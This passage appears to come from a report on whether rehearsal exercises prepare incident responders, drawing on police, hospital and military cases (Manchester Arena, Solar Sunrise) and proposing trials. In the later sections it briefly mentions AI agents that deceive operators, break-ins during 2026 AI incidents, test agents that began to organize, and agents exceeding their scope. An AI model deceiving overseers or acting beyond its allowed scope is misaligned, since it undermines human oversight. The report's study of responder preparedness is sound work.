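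Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which trained employees did no better than employees who were only emailed warnings about the consequences of future failures. The training may have worked mainly by reminding employees that phishing exists. Reminding responders that AI agents sometimes deceive people could similarly make them more suspicious of every agent, including honest ones, which would raise their false-alarm rate.

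### Trials of cyber exercises

Trials of cyber incident exercises are smaller and provide less evidence about real events. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Glas and colleagues with 144 students from cybersecurity courses at two universities. Some took an exercise that a commercial security operations center was already using for its junior analysts. The others took a redesigned version with structured feedback, step-by-step support and competition. The second group reported a better learning experience and finished sooner, but did not learn more than the first.

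Glas and colleagues measured how participants felt and what they knew. They compared two exercises, so their trial can't show whether either is better than no exercise. The participants were also students, not working analysts. According to the review, a standing weakness of research on security training is that it takes place "away from the job it is meant to change".

### Police officers who learned to consider other explanations

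The most relevant experiment comes from policing, where an officer who sees someone reach into a coat may have a few seconds to decide what that person intends. *A Cognitive View of Policing* (Dube, MacArthur and Shah, 2023) evaluated a course that teaches officers to consider what J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* calls "alternative interpretations of ambiguous scenarios".

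The randomized trial involved 2,070 officers in Chicago. In laboratory assessments, trained officers considered a wider range of evidence and came up with more explanations for people's actions, according to *A Cognitive View of Policing*. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Situational Decision Making* reports that, on duty, they were 23% less likely to use force and made 23% fewer discretionary arrests (those for offenses such as disorderly conduct).

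This experiment measured real performance, and it taught a skill close to the one an AI incident requires. It is better evidence for practicing with rival explanations than anything from cybersecurity. But it counted uses of force and arrests, which don't show whether officers had judged people's intentions correctly. The officers may have become slower to assume a threat without becoming better at recognizing one, which in signal detection terms would be a change in bias and not in sensitivity. A simple change in bias is less likely, though, because trained officers were as active as before and fewer of them were injured on duty. If they had merely started to overlook real threats, one would expect more injuries.

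The result contrasts with the disappointing trials of the analysis of competing hypotheses, which also makes people consider several explanations. This is possibly because the analysts were given the explanations, so the method couldn't help them think of new ones, whereas an officer on the street has to come up with them. If so, Tessel's card may help participants too much by listing all five explanations. An experienced group could start with a blank card and write its own.

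Police officers also have advantages over AI responders. They have dealt with other people all their lives, and they can use a new skill on their next shift, while a responder may wait a year for a real incident. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which security training no longer improved quiz scores after four or five months, and another in which the benefit lasted only about a month. An annual exercise could easily leave staff unprepared for most of the year. Short cases every month or two might work better, though nobody knows how quickly this skill fades.

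### When ambiguity gets in the way

Ambiguity has drawbacks even for people who benefit from it. In the Dutch experiment, the pilots with unpredictable practice generally took longer to identify what had failed, and three of them lost control of the aircraft's roll during practice. These pilots were experienced professionals learning to handle a new problem. The researchers cautioned that trainers need to consider how much unpredictability to use and when to introduce it.

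Beginners may be better off without simulated practice. Research on teaching has found that people new to a subject often learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving problems unaided, and that this advantage shrinks or reverses as they gain experience. Someone who has never read a tool-call log may spend an entire inject working out what a log collector is, then guess at the agent's motive. If the debrief shows that the guess was right, that person may learn to rely on guessing.

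Some exercise designers already adjust the difficulty to the group. *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training* (2026) draws on 28 exercises, with teams of 2 to 30 people, to describe a seven-hour session for organizations with little cybersecurity experience. The staff change the objectives and injects according to what participants do. This practical experience can't show how the same teams would have done with fixed injects.

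A sensible course for newcomers could start by telling them that the agent in Tessel's six cards was reckless, then having them explain how a reckless agent would have produced each card. Next they could judge several short cases in which the evidence strongly favors one explanation, and learn the answer after each. They would then play an exercise that remains unclear. Stopping at the clear cases would be a mistake, because they might end up like the 747 pilots, who performed perfectly until the emergency looked different.

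Practice with unclear cases may also teach people to hesitate. The police trial is some evidence against this, because officers who had learned to consider more explanations remained just as active. But an officer usually has to act within seconds, whereas a committee can delay a decision by asking for another log. Deadlines such as Tessel's at minute 80 are therefore an important part of the practice.

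A large company could test on its own staff whether practicing on unclear cases helps. It would randomly assign half its engineers to practice on clear cases and half to practice on a mixture of clear and unclear ones, for the same amount of time. A month later, each engineer would work alone to judge new cases of both kinds. The company would need 64 engineers in each group to reliably detect a difference of half a standard deviation. An average over all the engineers could hide a benefit for experienced ones and a loss for beginners, so the company should analyze beginners separately, which would require more people.

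## Exercises that were followed by real emergencies

A company that can't run a trial on its own staff can still study organizations that rehearsed an emergency and then had one. These cases are more realistic than any simulation, but the organizations that practiced weren't chosen at random, so it is hard to tell what effect the practice had. In two of the cases, the attackers' intent was unclear. In Manchester in 2017, police prepared for roaming gunmen after a lone suicide bomber had struck. In 1998, US officials feared that someone was preparing a strategic attack on military networks, but the intruders were teenagers.

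### Manchester's rehearsal

In May 2016, the emergency services in the Manchester area responded to a mock terrorist attack called Exercise Winchester Accord. Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'* reports that Michael Lawlor, a fire station manager, said in evidence that the exercise "did not run smoothly". The fire and ambulance services both waited for a call from the police, whose force duty officer (the inspector in charge of the first response) had too much to do.

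The exercise had therefore found a serious weakness a year before the bombing, and the police inspectorate found much the same one six months later. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reported that the inspectorate warned the force about relying too heavily on the duty officer. The force had held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the attack. The public Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) heard that much the same things had gone wrong in exercises as on the night of the attack, and found that the emergency services had not always corrected shortcomings they had identified.

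### The night of the bombing

At 22:31 on May 22, 2017, a bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as 14,000 people were leaving a concert. The Manchester Arena Inquiry reconstructed the response almost minute by minute. The duty officer, Inspector Dale Sexton, heard of the attack at 22:34 and immediately took on both of the force's senior command roles. At 22:43, firearms officers quickly checked the City Room. Four minutes later, Sexton declared Operation Plato, the plan for responding to a roaming attack by armed terrorists. By 23:15, a police commander was telling the ambulance service that the attack was a suicide bombing, not a shooting.

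Declaring Operation Plato was not obviously a mistake. The bomb contained about 3,000 metal nuts and other small objects, and people have compared being hit by one to being shot. Checking one room also couldn't rule out a gunman elsewhere in the building. When missing a gunman could lead to many deaths, even a low probability that there is one justifies sending armed police.

The larger failure was that new information didn't reach the people making decisions. Firearms officers soon established that there were no armed terrorists in the City Room, and they guarded its entrances. The police commander there thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody asked him. Only one paramedic entered the room in the first 44 minutes, and no firefighters came to help, although they had suitable stretchers. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried the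 injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables. The Inquiry concluded that one of the dead, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response.

Belief in a gunman can't fully explain the delay, because Sexton never told the other services that he had declared Operation Plato. According to The Independent, he testified that he kept it from them on purpose, fearing they would refuse to send people into the City Room. The Inquiry's chairman found instead that he failed to tell them because he was overburdened.

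Designers can learn from Sexton's account even if the chairman was right. Responders may avoid an alarming label if using it automatically triggers other actions. An engineer at Tessel might leave "possible deception" out of the incident log if those words would bring in the lawyers and shut down route planning. Participants should know before the exercise starts which labels trigger which actions, and who can withdraw a label. The facilitator could have them practice withdrawing a label by releasing a record that makes deception much less likely, then time how long the news takes to reach everyone who acted on the earlier suspicion.

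### Whether the rehearsed story shaped the first reading

Less than eight weeks before the bombing, health services in Manchester took part in Exercise Socrates, which simulated a simultaneous suicide bombing and roaming gun attack at the airport. Exercises like this one may have made responders expect gunmen.

The evidence that an exercise made officers expect a shooting is weak. Socrates mainly tested hospitals and ambulances, whereas a police inspector declared Operation Plato. Terrorists had used bombs and guns together in Paris in 2015, so an officer who had never attended an exercise might have feared a similar attack. In its conclusions, the Inquiry blamed poor communication, unclear or unfamiliar plans and a failure to learn from earlier exercises, but didn't say that any exercise had created this expectation.

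Andrea Bradbury, who had retired from counterterrorism policing two months earlier, was in the City Room to collect her daughter. She recognized immediately that a bomb had gone off and never thought a gun was involved. Despite her injuries, she phoned an on-call counterterrorism officer in the neighboring county three times, because she felt senior officers needed to know there had been a single explosion. Her experience probably helped her, but she was also in the room and Sexton wasn't, so we can't tell from her testimony how much each factor mattered.

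### What hospital staff gained from practice

Another case from the same city is more encouraging. In March 2017, 108 health service staff, mainly commanders, talked through a disaster with about 400 casualties in a tabletop called Exercise Elsa. A week later, in the Socrates exercise, ambulance and hospital staff handled 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both exercises tested a draft plan that fixed in advance how many casualties each hospital would take, so that ambulance controllers wouldn't have to phone around for beds.

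The ambulance service used this plan on the night of the bombing. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 21 health workers who had responded. One said that nobody would have chosen the draft plan without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. The Inquiry separately accepted that the plan had worked well, though it was concerned about how long patients took to reach hospital. This is the best evidence from Manchester that practice carried over to the real response, because it concerns a specific decision and the Inquiry, which was outside the exercises, judged the result.

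Interviewees also described smaller changes. One had learned in the exercise to keep operating rooms free for head injuries and did so that night. Staff treated injured parents and children together. Others had fixed a problem with blood supplies that the exercise exposed. A participant's account of a specific decision that the exercise changed is better evidence than a report of feeling ready, although both are self-reported.

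The survey results are much less impressive. Of the 86 people who answered, 36 had taken part in an exercise. Skryabina and colleagues compared the two groups on 18 measures, including how well they had performed, how clear their roles were and how well their organization had communicated. The only significant difference was in personal training, which people who had taken part in an exercise rated at 3.61 on average and the others rated at 3.06. With 18 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference this large (p = 0.001). The difference isn't very informative, however, because people who have recently had extra training would be expected to rate their training higher. The exercise group rated their own performance at 4.06 and the others rated theirs at 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

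When asked directly in the survey whether the exercise had improved their ability to respond, 24 of 28 Socrates participants said yes, compared with 5 of 13 Elsa participants. This may mean that acting out a response prepares people better than discussing it. The difference may also reflect who attended each exercise. Eight people attended both and are counted in both groups.

Skryabina and colleagues relied on volunteers describing their own performance months later, which is too weak a basis for their claim of "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. People who choose to attend exercises might have done well anyway. One interviewee said that some colleagues who had actively wanted to take part in the exercises had also responded on the night. But staff who had practiced also worked alongside those who hadn't and helped them, which would make any benefit of the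 exercises look smaller.

The wider literature has the same gap. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies and found that exercises improved participants' knowledge, competence and confidence immediately afterward. It was "not clear" whether the gains lasted or led to a better response in a real emergency, and only a few studies had examined this. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* reconsidered those 86 studies alongside 353 newer search results and kept 15, partly because it asked a narrower question about public health agencies. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness*, which maps European public health documents, lists 21 observations about exercises, learning and recovery. Seven had evidence from a completed exercise and one from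 a real event.

### Eligible Receiver and Solar Sunrise

In June 1997, the US military held Eligible Receiver 97, its first large exercise about an attack on the country's information systems. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reports that a red team from the National Security Agency played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to change US policies toward those countries. The team only simulated its attacks on power and emergency phone lines, but it actually broke into military networks, using commonly available tools. Other participants posed as North Korean special forces and hijacked a ship.

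The participants were therefore practicing their response to hostile states. Even so, one observer, Major General Byron of the Marine Corps, noted that it was hard to tell criminal activity from a directed attack, and so hard to decide whether the military or the police should respond.

Less than eight months later, real intrusions raised the same question. Throughout February 1998, intruders broke into Defense Department computers in a series of incidents known as Solar Sunrise. They exploited a well-known flaw in an operating system, planted a program to collect data, and came back for the results. The intrusions were widespread and looked coordinated, and they came while the United States was preparing for military operations in the Gulf. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a set of declassified briefing slides about both events, describes the pattern as suggesting preparation for a coordinated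 attack on defense systems. On February 26, the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. Israeli police later arrested a hacker called "The Analyzer" for his part in the intrusions. "We did it for the power," one of the hackers explained.

Several of the alarming clues were weak evidence of a state attack. Many intrusions followed the same steps, which fits both a military campaign and teenagers running the same program repeatedly. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, which seemed to connect the attacks to the Gulf, but any intruder can route traffic through other countries to hide their location. Both clues may have been about equally likely whether the intruders were a hostile state or a pair of hobbyists, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1. The lack of serious damage was more useful evidence, since a state preparing for war would have had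 more reason to cause some, though it might also have been waiting.

As in Manchester, the exercise may have made the more frightening explanation easier to believe, but the coming operations in the Gulf were reason enough to consider it. The slides rate hackers as the "most likely" culprits and name no suspected country. Whoever prepared them already knew about the arrests, so the rating isn't evidence of what officials thought at the time.

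According to the slides, Solar Sunrise confirmed the exercise's findings: warning systems were inadequate, legal questions remained open, and officials still had trouble working out who was attacking and why. The department took sensible steps that didn't require knowing either, such as starting a 24-hour watch, repairing vulnerable systems and sending teams to the worst-affected sites. Martelle credits the exercise with leading directly to the military's first joint command for defending computer networks. But the department created that command in December 1998, ten months after the real intrusions began, so it is impossible to say how much the exercise contributed.

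### Prior practice in the AI incidents of 2026

The accounts of the summer 2026 AI incidents from the developers, Hugging Face, AISI and METR shouldn't count as evidence for or against exercises. They were written to explain the break-ins and the models' behavior, and none was meant to compare responders who had practiced with those who hadn't. Anyone making that comparison would first have to establish who had rehearsed what.

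We can't infer from the results whether a team had trained. AISI's team may have stopped its runs quickly because it had practiced, or because nobody needs practice to take an alarm about escaping data seriously. Attending an AI exercise also doesn't mean having rehearsed the relevant problem. OpenAI executives have taken part in a US Army tabletop exercise, but its scenario was an adversary attacking Army networks, which is poor preparation for noticing that one's own test agents have started to organize.

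OpenAI's staff had a kind of unplanned rehearsal in the agents' earlier message boards, which they handled as technical problems. Each apparently successful repair may have made it easier for them to see the next episode as another repair job, though this is speculation. A series of exercises in which the agent always turns out to be harmless could similarly teach complacency, and designers should take that risk as seriously as the risk of teaching people to expect hostile AIs.

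### Why these cases can't show cause

Nobody knows how Manchester's hospitals would have coped without Exercise Socrates, or whether its police would have done even worse without the Winchester Accord exercise. Comparing staff who had taken part in an exercise with those who hadn't doesn't answer these questions, because the groups weren't randomly assigned and they worked together during the emergency.

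An exercise can also resemble a later event by chance. Suppose a police force runs 100 exercises, and each has an independent 5% chance of closely resembling the next attack. The chance that at least one will match is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%. People will remember an exercise that matched, and an inquiry or journal article may examine it, while the others attract no attention. The lessons are selected in the same way, because an organization has good reason to publicize an exercise that seems to have saved lives and little reason to publicize one that misled its staff.

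Even an organization's account of its own actions can be wrong. When Lord Kerslake reviewed the response to the Manchester bombing, the Chief Constable told him the force could demonstrate that Sexton had informed the other services about Operation Plato. The Manchester Arena Inquiry found that this was untrue, and that the Chief Constable had only repeated what others had told him. Staff memories of how an exercise affected their thinking deserve at least as much caution, since a police force got such an important fact wrong within a year or so.

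### A study that could

A better study would assign the practice at random and measure people's judgment during their ordinary work. It could also test directly whether a rehearsed story affects how responders interpret unclear facts.

Suppose 63 companies each enter four on-call teams, and a lottery splits the companies into three groups of 21. One group runs exercises in which the AI is always hostile, another runs exercises with varied causes, and the third holds a planning meeting of the same length. The lottery assigns whole companies because colleagues teach each other, as they did in Manchester. This reduces precision somewhat, since teams from the same company tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the 84 teams in each group provide as much information as 84 / (1 + 3 × 0.1), or about 65, independent teams. That is just enough to reliably detect a difference of half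 a standard deviation between two groups.

Over the following year, each team gets two planted incidents on a copied system, months apart and in random order. The teams agreed in advance but don't know the dates. In one, the agent misread its task, and in the other it deceived its operators. Everyone writes down probabilities before discussion.

| Result for teams that practiced only with hostile AIs, compared with the planning-meeting group | What it would suggest |
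|---|---|
| Higher estimates of deception in both incidents | Practice made them more suspicious without making them better at telling the cases apart |
| Higher estimates only when the agent deceived | Practice improved their judgment |
| Higher estimates only when the agent misread its task | The rehearsed story misled them |
| No difference in either incident | Practice had little effect on how they read the evidence, or the study was too small to detect it |

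The same comparisons for the varied group would show whether changing the hidden truth avoids the problem. The researchers should publish their measures before the study begins and publish the results however they turn out. The people scoring the responses shouldn't know which group a company was in.

Planted incidents are still simulations, so the companies would also record every real case in which an agent exceeded its scope. They would note how long the team took to cut the agent's access, what cause the team first recorded and when it revised that explanation. Suppose 50% of teams without practice cut access within half an hour, and practice raises this to 75%. Detecting that improvement would take about 58 independent incidents in each group, or roughly four per company after allowing for similarities within companies. Each company might well have that many small scope violations in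 a year. Disasters will hopefully be much rarer, so the study still couldn't show how practiced teams perform in the worst cases.

A public body could do something similar at much lower cost. If more companies apply for its free exercises than it can serve, it could choose among them by lottery and later compare the incident reports of companies that won a place with those of companies that didn't. Regulators would need to add two questions to the report form, asking which exercises the responders had attended in the past year and what the cause turned out to be in each exercise.
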